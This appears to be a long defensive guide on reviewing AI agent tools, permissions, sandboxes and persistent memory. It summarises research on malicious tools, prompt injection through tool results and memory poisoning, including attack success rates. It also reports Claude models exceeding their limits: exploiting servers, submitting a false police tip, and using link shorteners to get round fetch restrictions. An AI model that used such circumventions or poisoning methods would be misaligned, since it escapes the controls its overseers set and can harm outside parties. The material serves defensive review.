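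A tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same, and saved definitions don't reveal this. *ProbeID* checks for such changes by repeating earlier test requests to a tool and comparing the answers. In a simulation where a trusted tool turned malicious, this check cut the share of tool calls that returned false values from 6.3% to 1.7%. But when the researchers applied the agent study's acceptance rule to the seven tools that had actually changed, it rejected only three. For three of the four accepted tools, the researchers had only one recorded request each, which was too little evidence for the rule to reject them.

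Pinning also fails if the software doesn't enforce it. In September 2026, AIR disclosed such a flaw, which it named *Plugin4Shell*, in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that these agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that the code they received matched it. AIR says marketplaces can't fix the flaw, so users have to update the agents. A reviewer can compare the hash of the installed files with that of the reviewed copy instead of relying on the agent's own check.

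Some agents install packages while running. A coding agent may install a missing library or follow an installation command in a skill's documentation. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 ClawHub skills had a risky installation instruction in SKILL.md, compared with about 40 that had one in an installation script. The harness doesn't run either automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md each time it uses the skill and may request the command. The reviewer's list and a pre-release scan miss these packages because they are installed later. The environment can enforce the approved list by blocking public registries and offering an internal one that contains only reviewed versions.

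### How well scanners recognise malicious tools

Reviewers can't read every component by hand, so they use scanners to decide which ones need attention. In February 2026, Hu, Jia and colleagues tested six scanners in *MalTool*. They built 1,300 small malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours such as stealing credentials, deleting files or hijacking a processor. They also hid malicious code in 5,727 real tools. To measure false alarms, they used 1,147 real repositories they assumed were harmless.

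VirusTotal, Bandit and Semgrep are general tools for finding malware or insecure code, while the other three scanners target agent tools. The last row of the table counts a tool as flagged if any of the six flagged it. These averages come from the study's separate results for each behaviour and type of repository:

| Scanner | Small malicious tools missed | Real tools with hidden malicious code missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
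|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | Over 99% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

The combined scanner missed 8% of the malicious repositories and flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. Hu and colleagues report its overall accuracy as 81%. A scanner that flagged everything would have scored 86%, because most of the test material was malicious.

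Real registries contain far fewer malicious components. As a rough illustration, suppose that 0.16% of tools are malicious, the rate Liu and colleagues confirmed among skills. Of 10,000 tools, 16 would be malicious. The combined scanner would flag about 15 of them, along with some 6,500 harmless tools. Cisco's scanner would flag only six, but with about 60 false alarms, few enough for a small team to investigate. It would miss the other ten, so a clean result would be little evidence that a tool is safe.

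The malicious tools in the test were artificial, and the harmless set may have included a few malicious ones, although the researchers found none when they inspected 200 flagged tools. Bandit looks for insecure code, so some of its apparent false alarms may have been real weaknesses in non-malicious tools. VirusTotal's result is the easiest to misuse. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware, so a clean report on a newly written tool is almost no evidence of safety.

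### What static analysis of agent code can find

Static analysis examines code without running it. One common method, taint analysis, follows data from an untrusted source through the program to see whether it can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. General-purpose analysers don't identify which functions a model can call, or which settings in an MCP configuration matter.

Agent Audit, introduced in March 2026, adds that knowledge (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026, *AGENT AUDIT*). It analyzes an agent's Python code and configuration files. It traces data inside each function and gives more weight to findings in functions that the agent can call as tools. It also looks for exposed credentials, excessive privileges and unsafe MCP settings, such as access to the whole file system. Another command connects to a running MCP server and checks its tool descriptions without calling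 any tools.

The developers tested it on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws:

| Analyser | Flaws found | Flaws missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 |

Agent Audit found 95% of the 42 flaws, and 13% of its reports were false alarms. Bandit's results add up to only 37 flaws, so its reported detection rate of 29.7% isn't quite comparable with the others. Ten of the 42 flaws were in MCP configurations, which Semgrep's rules didn't cover. These results are good evidence that agent-specific rules find flaws that general ones miss.

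These results are weaker evidence of how Agent Audit would perform on an unfamiliar product, because the benchmark is small and the same team assembled it and wrote the rules. The benchmark may also understate false alarms, since Bandit raised none here but flagged 63% of the harmless repositories in *MalTool*. Agent Audit doesn't follow data from one function to another, and it analyses JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching patterns. One of its two misses was a credential in a Markdown file, the format that skills use for their instructions.

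AgentSecGraph, from October 2026, is designed to help a reviewer interpret findings. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the example of three tools that all run a system command. The first passes the agent's input straight into the command. The second replaces that input with a fixed value before running the command. The third accepts the agent's input but checks it against an allowlist. A scanner that looks only for the command would report all three alike. AgentSecGraph draws a small graph for each such operation, showing where its input may come from and what checks appear to restrict it.

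Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 agent repositories, where it flagged 23,866 sensitive operations. It found a possible path from an outside input for 41% of them and a possible safeguard for 13%. These figures aren't vulnerability counts. In a separate exercise, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in a controlled setting. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 didn't qualify as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or limits on use. Cui reports no detection or false-alarm rate, so the share of real flaws AgentSecGraph would find is still unknown.

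Its gaps are widest where agents depend on third parties. It found a path from an outside input for 84% of the operations that write files, but for only 11% of those that call external tools. It recovered no information about the privileges any operation would run with, because these depend on how an organisation deploys the agent. Neither analyser can inspect the code of a remote server or of a package that the agent will install later, or predict how the model will respond to text in a tool's reply.

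## Reviewing tool interfaces and permissions

A tool interface consists of the name, description, parameters, permissions and return values through which an agent uses a function or service. Even a reviewed version of a tool from a trusted supplier can be dangerous if its interface leaves too many choices to the model.

Following a single tool call is the easiest way to find the weak points. For example, a company's support agent might receive a ticket from a customer who paid twice for the same month. The agent needs to look up the account, confirm the second payment and refund it. The lookup alone can go wrong in the choice of tool, the parameters, the permission check, the execution or the returned text.

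### The description and the choice of tool

The model often has little information about a tool beyond its definition, so a wrong description leads to wrong calls. If a function described as "look up an account" also unlocks the account, the agent may unlock accounts and report only lookups. To catch this, the reviewer compares each description with the code or, for a remote tool, with the results of test calls. OpenAI advises teams to record the expected effect of every approved capability, and the reviewer can compare the test results with that record.

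Agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, and poor or deliberately misleading descriptions can make tool selection unreliable. A supplier who describes a lookup tool as the most accurate one available might receive calls meant for the company's own tool, along with the customer details passed as parameters. The agencies recommend a standard description format that avoids persuasive language. To check whether wording influences the model's choices, a team can rewrite the descriptions in neutral terms, run the same tickets several times with each version, and compare which tools the model selects.

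Accurate tool descriptions can also lead an agent to choose the wrong tool when they overlap. An agent with one tool for current customers and another for an old archive may search the archive and miss the second payment. If the task doesn't need the archive, the team should remove that tool.

A tool's description can affect an agent that never calls that tool. For example, a line about payments in one tool's description can influence how the model uses another tool, because both descriptions are in the model's context. Reviewers should read the tool definitions together and ask for an explanation of any sentence that concerns a different tool.

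### Functions and parameters

Once the model has picked a tool, the possible harm depends on how much that tool can do. The agencies describe an update agent with broad write access to the files on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. A tool that could only install a named patch from an approved list could not have deleted the logs.

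Familiar services also need careful review because, as OpenAI points out, approving access to a service isn't the same as approving every action it offers. Searching tickets, changing records, sending external messages and administering the service carry different risks. In the support example, a single account-management function that can read, edit, refund and close accounts should be split into four functions. The reviewer can then allow reading, limit refunds and leave out the function that closes accounts.

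The model also writes the parameters, and hostile text in a ticket may influence them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists weak schemas among the typical flaws at this stage. A schema is the formal description of what a function accepts. If the lookup tool accepts any database query, parameterised queries no longer protect the database, because the model writes the whole command and text from the ticket may have shaped it. The survey therefore covers SQL injection, a flaw much older than language models.

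A lookup that accepts only a customer number is safer, but a number in the right format can still belong to somebody else. The tool therefore has to check what each value refers to as well as its type. Before making a refund, it can confirm that the payment exists, that the customer who opened the ticket made it, that the refund is no larger than the payment and that nobody has refunded it already. Testers can call the tool directly with values the model would rarely produce, such as a negative amount or another customer's number.

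### Why permission needs checking at every call

Some systems decide at start-up which tools an agent may use, then reuse that decision for later requests. The agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that sorts support tickets and calls internal tools to retrieve account information. The organisation adds another supplier's scheduling component without examining its privileges thoroughly, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises that component. Because the agent still relies on its stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can use it to call sensitive account-management functions that should have required a check on each request. The organisation has also separated its agents poorly, so the attacker moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds, obtains data and manipulates payments.

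The start-up check came too early to be much use, because it could establish only whether this agent might ever need to change an account. At the time of a call, the system can also check which account the agent wants to change, how, and which ticket it is working on, and can refuse the change if the account has nothing to do with that ticket. A decision stored at start-up also does not reflect later events, such as an administrator withdrawing the agent's access or the security team learning of the compromise.

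The agencies recommend central policy checks for each action. Two quick tests show whether a system makes these checks. A tester can withdraw a permission while the agent is working and see whether the next call fails. The tester can also use the agent's credentials to request an account unrelated to the current ticket and see whether the system refuses. Developers may want to cache decisions for speed. The risk is fairly small if a cached decision lasts a few seconds and covers one account, but keeping decisions until the next restart does not solve the problem in the agencies' scenario.

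A per-call check can still approve a harmful action that fits the task. If an attacker opens a ticket about their own account and persuades the agent to issue a refund they aren't owed, the account, ticket and function all match, so the tool's own payment checks have to stop the refund.

### Sandboxes, outbound limits and credentials

The environment in which an approved call runs limits what a mistake can affect. A sandbox restricts the files, processes and network connections available to the code inside it. Sandboxing is especially important for tools that run whatever the model writes, such as a shell, because no reviewer can list in advance everything such a tool might do. The agencies also advise isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, which keeps a compromised agent from erasing the record of what it did.

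Configuration errors can undo this protection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate search of recent internal tests, which found no model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach forbidden external resources. The search did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to an external compromise. A reviewer should therefore test the sandbox from the inside by trying to open a connection it should block, and repeat the test after any change to the environment.

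Outbound access is fairly easy to limit for a support agent, which may need to reach only a few of the company's own systems. Agents that read the web are harder to restrict, because even a request for a page can carry data out in the address. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers have built systems to stop agents from automatically fetching addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. Some also offer a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials and so has less to leak.

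Anthropic's chat assistant has a similar rule. Its fetch tool was meant to open only addresses that the user had entered or its search tool had returned, so that hostile text couldn't make it send out private data in a web address. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had discovered that the tool also accepted some addresses supplied by web pages. Ordinary code enforced the rule reliably, but the rule allowed too many addresses. Each exception to a limit on outbound requests therefore needs its own test.

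Narrow, short-lived credentials limit what an attacker can do after stealing them. In OpenAI's scheme, a new task gets a token tied to the software running the agent and to the user or system that started the work. The software exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each meant for a specific resource and action. An attacker who steals a credential that can read a single account for ten minutes gets far less access than one who steals a permanent key to the customer database.

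Even after a team stops issuing short-lived credentials, existing ones stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them. Stopping the agent may not cancel them, and revoking them doesn't stop work already under way, so the emergency plan needs to include both stopping the agent and revoking its credentials. A drill can measure how long access lasts after someone stops the agent. The Frontier Model Forum says permissions that expire after each task are awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

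### What the tool returns

Hostile text can reach the model through any tool's result, even one from the company's own database. For example, an account record might have a notes field containing text that customers wrote, so a lookup would return their text from a system the whole company trusts.

The simplest remedy is for the tool to return less data. To confirm a double payment, the model needs dates and amounts, and a properly validated date or number cannot contain an instruction. If the tool omits free text unless the task requires it, most lookups will return nothing that an attacker wrote. The tool should limit error messages in the same way, since they may repeat the input that caused them.

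Sometimes the agent has to read free text, such as the ticket itself. A harness can mark this text as outside content, but Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks usually get past such markers. The later steps therefore have to be safe even when the model follows instructions in the text.

### Harmless tools that combine

A tool that reads account records and a tool that sends email may each pass review, but together they can disclose a customer's record to a stranger. OpenAI gives this pairing as an example of a risky combination. Another is a shell with unrestricted outbound access, which can bypass higher-level controls. Even if a company limits its email tool to approved recipients, the agent could send the same data from the shell.

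Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical, because an agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 sets of three. It is quicker to label each tool by whether it brings in untrusted text, reads private data, or can change or send something. These are the properties in Meta's Rule of Two, applied to individual tools. The reviewer can then concentrate on combinations that bring these properties together.

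Repeated calls to one tool can add up in the same way. Natanzi and Tang mention expensive tool loops, which can exhaust a service or run up a large bill even if each call is legitimate. A cap on calls per task limits the damage.

### CaMeL and rules that follow the data

A per-call check usually covers the action an agent requests but not where the details came from. A request to send a file to an address looks the same whether the user or an attacker supplied the address. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program and tracks where such details came from.

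Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the project plan to the address in Dana's latest email. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. A first model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the email, extracts an address from it, gets the plan and sends the plan to that address.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the extraction step, it gives the email to a second model, which can't call any tools and can only return a value.
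3. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may receive it. Here, the address came from an email, and only certain people may receive the plan.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with the security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Hidden instructions in the email to forward other files have no effect on the program, because it has no step for forwarding those files and the model that read the instructions can't add one. An attacker might still get the second model to return the wrong address. The record of origin helps in that case because the policy can block sending the plan to an address taken from an email unless the recipient is already allowed to see the plan.

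The Frontier Model Forum calls these guarantees deterministic, but they depend on a correct interpreter and well-written policies. They also don't ensure that the data is true. If Dana's email gives a false delivery date and the user asks for a summary, the summary will contain the false date.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee, but many AgentDojo tasks suit a program written in advance. A coding agent often can't choose its next step until it has seen the result of the last one.

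Later work suggests that this approach reduces performance more in less predictable settings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a graphical interface. A planner writes the entire plan, including branches for different situations, before the agent sees anything an attacker might control. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The researchers also found that an attacker who controls part of the screen could steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. CaMeL is therefore a better fit for the support agent, whose refunds nearly all follow the same steps, than for an agent that has to navigate unfamiliar websites.

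### Asking the user to confirm

When no rule can settle whether an action is right, the system can ask a person, who needs enough information to decide. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A user asked "Allow the email tool?" has almost nothing to judge, but could see the problem if the request read "Send customer 4471's account record to an address outside the company". It would also help to add that the address came from the ticket.

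The harness should build the approval prompt from the actual call, because a summary written by the model could repeat whatever misled the model. In July 2026, researchers found that the approval prompts of several coding agents misdescribed the action the user was approving. A reviewer can compare the displayed prompt with the logged call, and should include some calls with long or unusual parameters.

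Accurate prompts also fail if people stop reading them. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Approving about 13 requests for each one refused makes it easy to form a habit of approving without reading. The figure doesn't prove that users have formed this habit, since most of the requests were probably fine.

Some people turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the same agent auto-approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably switched to watching its work and stepping in when needed. That approach can be reasonable for edits to a local file, which are easy to reverse, but it is a poor way to supervise outgoing payments.

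A team can reduce the number of approval prompts by making more actions safe to run without approval. For example, nobody needs to approve a test run in a sandbox that has no network access or valuable data. For riskier actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring several agents to agree when the stakes are moderate, and adding human approval when they are high. But agreement among agents is weak evidence that an action is safe if they have all read the same hostile text. Before relying on human approval, a team can test it with a few clearly wrong but harmless requests and count how many of them users approve.

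### Reach matters without an attacker

An agent with too much access can do harm even when nobody is attacking it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

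Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of action by Claude, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Each suggests a control that doesn't depend on the model's judgement:

| What Claude did | A control outside the model |
|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Outbound limits block servers that the task doesn't need |
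| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | The browser tool can read pages but needs separate permission to submit anything |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | The data's owner checks authorisation on the server at each request |
| Used link-shortening services to get round limits in its fetch tool | The network checks the final destination as well as the address the model supplied |

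Anthropic withheld many details to protect the sites, so the second column lists suitable controls rather than measures the company has announced. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. If the agent had worked on saved copies of the pages, it could have filled in the same form without sending anything.

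The police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic's search for its earlier cybersecurity incidents shows how hard such actions can be to find afterwards. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts turned up three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A network log of outbound connections would have given investigators a more direct place to start.

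Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Blocking a single call may therefore lead the model to try another route. Anthropic has built a classifier for its test environments to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A product team could similarly end a task after a few refused calls.

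These reports don't show how often an ordinary agent does such things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of the AISI evaluation where it attempted a supply-chain attack. But AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, and the task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, so the rate for an agent that answers support tickets could be far lower.

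Anthropic is changing its training to make these actions less likely. It has also cut live web access for internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. If the block works, a model in a test can't contact a real police department, whatever it tries. The block also makes tests less realistic, since a model may find an imitation website easier to recognise as a test. A company that sells a browsing agent can't cut off the web in its product, but it can let the agent read pages freely, require a separate permission before the agent submits a form, and log each submission so that someone notices a mistake within hours.

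## Reviewing persistent memory

Controls on tool calls limit what an agent can do during a session. If the agent has persistent memory, text it reads today can influence a tool call it makes next month, in a session where nothing looks suspicious. Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's memory to change its later behaviour.

### The memory cycle

Memory systems differ a good deal in their details, but most go through the same steps:

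1. The user, the harness or the agent writes something to the memory store.
2. The store keeps it, either word for word or after a model has summarised it, extracted facts from it or linked it to older entries.
3. When a new request arrives, software searches the store for relevant entries. It may match keywords, or it may compare meanings by turning each text into a list of numbers and finding the entries closest to the request.
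4. The harness places those entries in the context, next to the new request.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two equations, which in slightly simpler symbols are:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, Sₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t, Sₜ is everything that happened in that session, including tool results, and U is the process that writes to memory. In the second equation, xₜ is the user's new request, ρ is the memory search, and cₜ is the text it adds to the context. A hostile tool result in the first session is part of S₁, so it can enter M₁ and from there reach the context of any later session.

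An agent often writes to its memory without the user's involvement. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways a write can start. Text in the context may explicitly ask the agent to remember something. The system prompt may tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant. The harness may condense a long conversation and store the summary. The agent may also turn a task it has completed into a procedure for next time. In the last three cases, a model decides what to keep.

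A reviewer will find several kinds of memory, sometimes in one product:

| Kind of memory | Who usually writes it | How hostile text in it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The harness, automatically | It comes back in a summary of an earlier session |
| Saved preferences | The user, or the agent from what it has read | It passes for something the user wants |
| Shared knowledge base | Staff, document imports and sometimes agents | It reaches every user whose question retrieves it |
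| The agent's own notes | The agent | It looks like past experience, or becomes a procedure that the agent follows |

### What a test of one session misses

Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely states that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the preference might forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

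To measure this, they joined AgentDojo tasks into runs of 3 to 35 sessions. They added hostile text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. Each session started with a fresh context, so the text could affect later sessions only through memory. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, using attack text that a second model had tuned to each system:

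| Memory system | Attack succeeded in the first session | Attack succeeded in at least one later session | Share of later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 71% | 44% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% | 30% |
| Letta | 26% | 51% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 40% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% | 9% |

A tester who stopped after one session would have reported a 4% attack success rate for Graphiti, although the attack later succeeded in 30% of the runs. The gap is partly because the average run had nearly eight later sessions, which gave the attack more chances to succeed. But the share of individual tasks affected was also higher in later sessions for all five systems. Much of this increase is due to the tuning, which selected text for its effect on later tasks. With untuned text, attacks succeeded in 21% to 25% of first sessions and in 8% to 21% of later tasks.

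Standard benchmarks may not cover persistent memory. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, checked all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo and found none that carries memory from one session to another. A team can build its own test by planting text in one session, ending that session, and giving the agent related tasks in several new ones. The team should also inspect the memory store after each session, because an entry that has had no effect so far may have one later.

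### What access the attackers had

Whether a published result applies to a product depends largely on what the researchers allowed the attacker to do. In AgentPoison, an early demonstration from 2024, Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base that were retrieved when a query contained a chosen trigger. They assumed the attacker could write to the store directly, which is realistic for a knowledge base that many people can edit but much less so for a private store behind a user's account.

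MINJA (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for direct access to memory. The attacker sends queries to the agent, and the agent itself saves the harmful records. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) consider both attacks impractical because the attacker would need the user's credentials. This objection is fair for a personal assistant but weaker for a company agent whose users share one memory, since any of them could send the queries.

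Torres and colleagues limited their own attacker to sending emails and calendar invitations. Dash and colleagues also assumed an outsider, who could place text in web pages, documents, emails or tool results but could not read the memory or write to it directly. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, allowed somewhat more, including some attacks through the user's own messages. All three found high success rates against agents without added defences:

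| Study | Agents tested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | Five memory designs, each with four models | Agents stored about 98% of the hostile content, and the activation rate averaged about 60% |
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B | OpenClaw stored 34% and HERMES 67%; of the stored entries, 17% and 65% affected a later session |
| Gao and colleagues | Ten models with three kinds of store | The later response matched the attacker's aim in 63% of cases |

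The activation rate is how often the planted entry changed the agent's behaviour as the attacker intended. Torres and colleagues tested 16 attack scenarios, five times each, on agents whose memory already held a simulated working week. They followed each attack with a request that matched the planted content. Their 60% activation rate is therefore a good measure of what happens when a user makes such a request, but it doesn't measure how often users make one.

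The difference between OpenClaw and HERMES is probably the most useful result for someone choosing settings. Multiplying the storage rate by the later effect for each class of attack, then averaging, gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and about 43% on HERMES. Both used the same model, but HERMES saves more freely and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues note that writing and retrieving more freely also helps agents with long tasks, so a team that tightens these settings may give up some usefulness. Their tests of email, Slack and web browsing supplied the hostile text in a labelled block instead of through a real tool call, so rates in a live product could differ.

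Detectors built for prompt injection missed many of these attacks. A ChatGPT model that Torres and colleagues used to look for injections flagged 85% of the texts that gave commands but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of attacks with explicit instructions and 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Such a detector can't identify a false statement about a colleague's new address from the text alone, because the same sentence could be true.

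Researchers have also reported memory poisoning in commercial products. Dash and colleagues cite disclosures involving Google's Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure. These are evidence that the problem extends beyond research prototypes, though they don't show how often the attacks succeed.

### Who can write, and what is on record about origin

The reviewer should first list every route by which text can enter memory, including automatic summaries. The design documents may omit some routes, so a tester can put a harmless, distinctive sentence in each of an email, a web page and a tool result, run a normal task on each, and then search the memory store. If the sentence from the email appears as a user preference, anyone who can email the user can add preferences to memory.

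Routes into memory from outside the user's messages deserve the most attention, because in Gao and colleagues' tests, poisoning through tool results and messages from other agents worked more often than poisoning through the user's input. A team could require the user to confirm any new preference that didn't come from their own message. It could also require a developer's approval before the agent saves a procedure, as it would for changes to a project instruction file. Dash and colleagues found no content inspection before HERMES saves a new procedure, and they warn that its self-improvement loop can build later versions around a harmful step.

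Many teams will want to check entries automatically before saving them. Gao and colleagues show how far this goes with a check that compares each new entry with existing memory:

| Where the harm lies | Attacks that worked without a defence | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| In a single entry | 45% | 5% |
| In several entries that are plausible separately | 52% | 23% |
| In an entry that matters only in a certain situation | 77% | 28% |

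Checking a memory entry when it is written is worthwhile, but the harm may not be visible yet. For example, one entry might say that a company has a second server, another that this server is faster, and a third might give its address. A sensible reviewer would approve each entry, but an agent that later retrieves all three could send data to an attacker. Combining checks at writing and retrieval reduced the overall rate from 63% to 11%, while accuracy on clean tasks fell by less than one percentage point.

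Torres and colleagues built a similar defence, AM-Sentry, in which models score each entry before it is saved and screen it again when it is retrieved. With the strictest settings, average attack success fell below 12% for three of the four models and to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect on usefulness was small. However, the attackers in their tests didn't know about the defence, and adaptive attackers have broken many published filters.

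Recording where a memory entry came from helps when its wording doesn't show whether to trust it. "Dana's address has changed" is more trustworthy if the user typed it than if it came from a stranger's email, but a memory system that extracts facts may keep the sentence and drop the source. The harness should therefore record the source, session and date itself. Dash and colleagues point out that models can't reliably tell which source a statement came from once several are in the context, so asking the agent afterwards is unreliable. A reviewer can pick a few entries from a test store and ask the team to trace each one back to the email, page or message it came from.

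### Separation, expiry and deletion

In a shared memory store, one user's poisoned session can affect everyone else, and one user's private details can turn up in another's answers. Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores from their study, so their rates don't cover this case. The basic test is to save a distinctive fact as one user and then ask for it as another. The search should enforce the separation by selecting only the signed-in user's entries, because an instruction to the model is not an access control. Where users need common knowledge, a team can let the agent read the shared store and require a person to approve additions.

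Separating memory by task may also help. When Yang and colleagues mixed office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in one run, text planted for one type of task also caused harmful actions during other types in four of the five memory systems, though less often than in the targeted type.

The effects of old entries don't reliably fade by themselves. In runs of up to 60 sessions, the effect weakened over time in four of the systems, but in Letta it still affected around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack, probably because Letta supplies its core memory in every session. In the same study, when each memory was filled with about 48 harmless conversations before the attack, the attack no longer worked against Letta but still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs against Memora.

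An explicit expiry date is more predictable. The period should depend on what the entry could do. A preference for short summaries can stay for years, but a supplier's bank details should need fresh confirmation. Gao and colleagues leave gradual expiry for future work, so there is little basis for recommending a particular number of days. If the agent summarises or copies an entry, the new version should keep the original's expiry date so that rewriting an entry doesn't renew it.

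An administrator who deletes only the original poisoned entry could leave the attack in place, because when an agent acts on that entry, its record of the session can become a new poisoned entry. In Yang and colleagues' tests of the tuned attacks, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved hostile text, depending on the memory system, got at least some of it from these later entries.

Reviewers should ask who can view the entries, who can delete them, and whether deletion also removes summaries and copies derived from them. Users are well placed to notice a preference they never expressed, provided they can see it in plain language. The security team needs to be able to search the whole store, so there should be limits on who may read private entries. Regular snapshots let the team restore the store to a point before the attack, but everything saved since then is lost. The team can test these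 controls by planting a marked entry, letting the agent use it for a few sessions, deleting it, and searching for what remains.

### Whether a memory can justify a sensitive action

Even with these measures, some false entries will get through. The harm then depends on what the agent is allowed to do based on memory alone. It can use a remembered preference to format a report, but shouldn't rely on one to pay a new account or skip a security check. Payment details should come from the supplier record or a new instruction from the user, and the system that makes the payment should check that they do.

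When applying Meta's Rule of Two, a reviewer should count a session as processing untrusted input if it retrieves a memory entry created from a stranger's email, even if the agent opens no email in that session.

### How MemLineage tracks the origin of entries

MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou introduced in May 2026, is designed to keep memory useful while preventing untrusted entries from justifying sensitive actions. It addresses a gap in simple records of authorship. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document and saves a summary of it. In a later session, the agent retrieves only the summary and proposes to send an email based on it. The record correctly names the agent as the summary's author but doesn't show that the content came from an outside document.

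MemLineage handles the summary as follows:

1. When the agent saves it, software outside the model records the author, the time, a fingerprint of the source data and the earlier entries that were in the context. It signs this record with the author's cryptographic key, so that later changes become detectable.
2. The software adds a fingerprint of the signed entry to a log that can only grow.
3. It gives the summary a trust label based on the entries it came from.
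4. When a later session retrieves the summary, the software verifies the signature and the log, and attaches the label to the text.
5. Before a sensitive tool call, a gate checks the labels of the memories behind the call's parameters. It can allow the call, refuse it, ask the user, or have the agent try again without the untrusted text. It can also replace a doubtful parameter with a value from an authorised source.

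Labels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for outside content. Each earlier entry p has a weight w between 0 and 1, which estimates how much it influenced the new entry c. With a threshold τ, the label is:

trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among earlier entries with w(p, c) > τ

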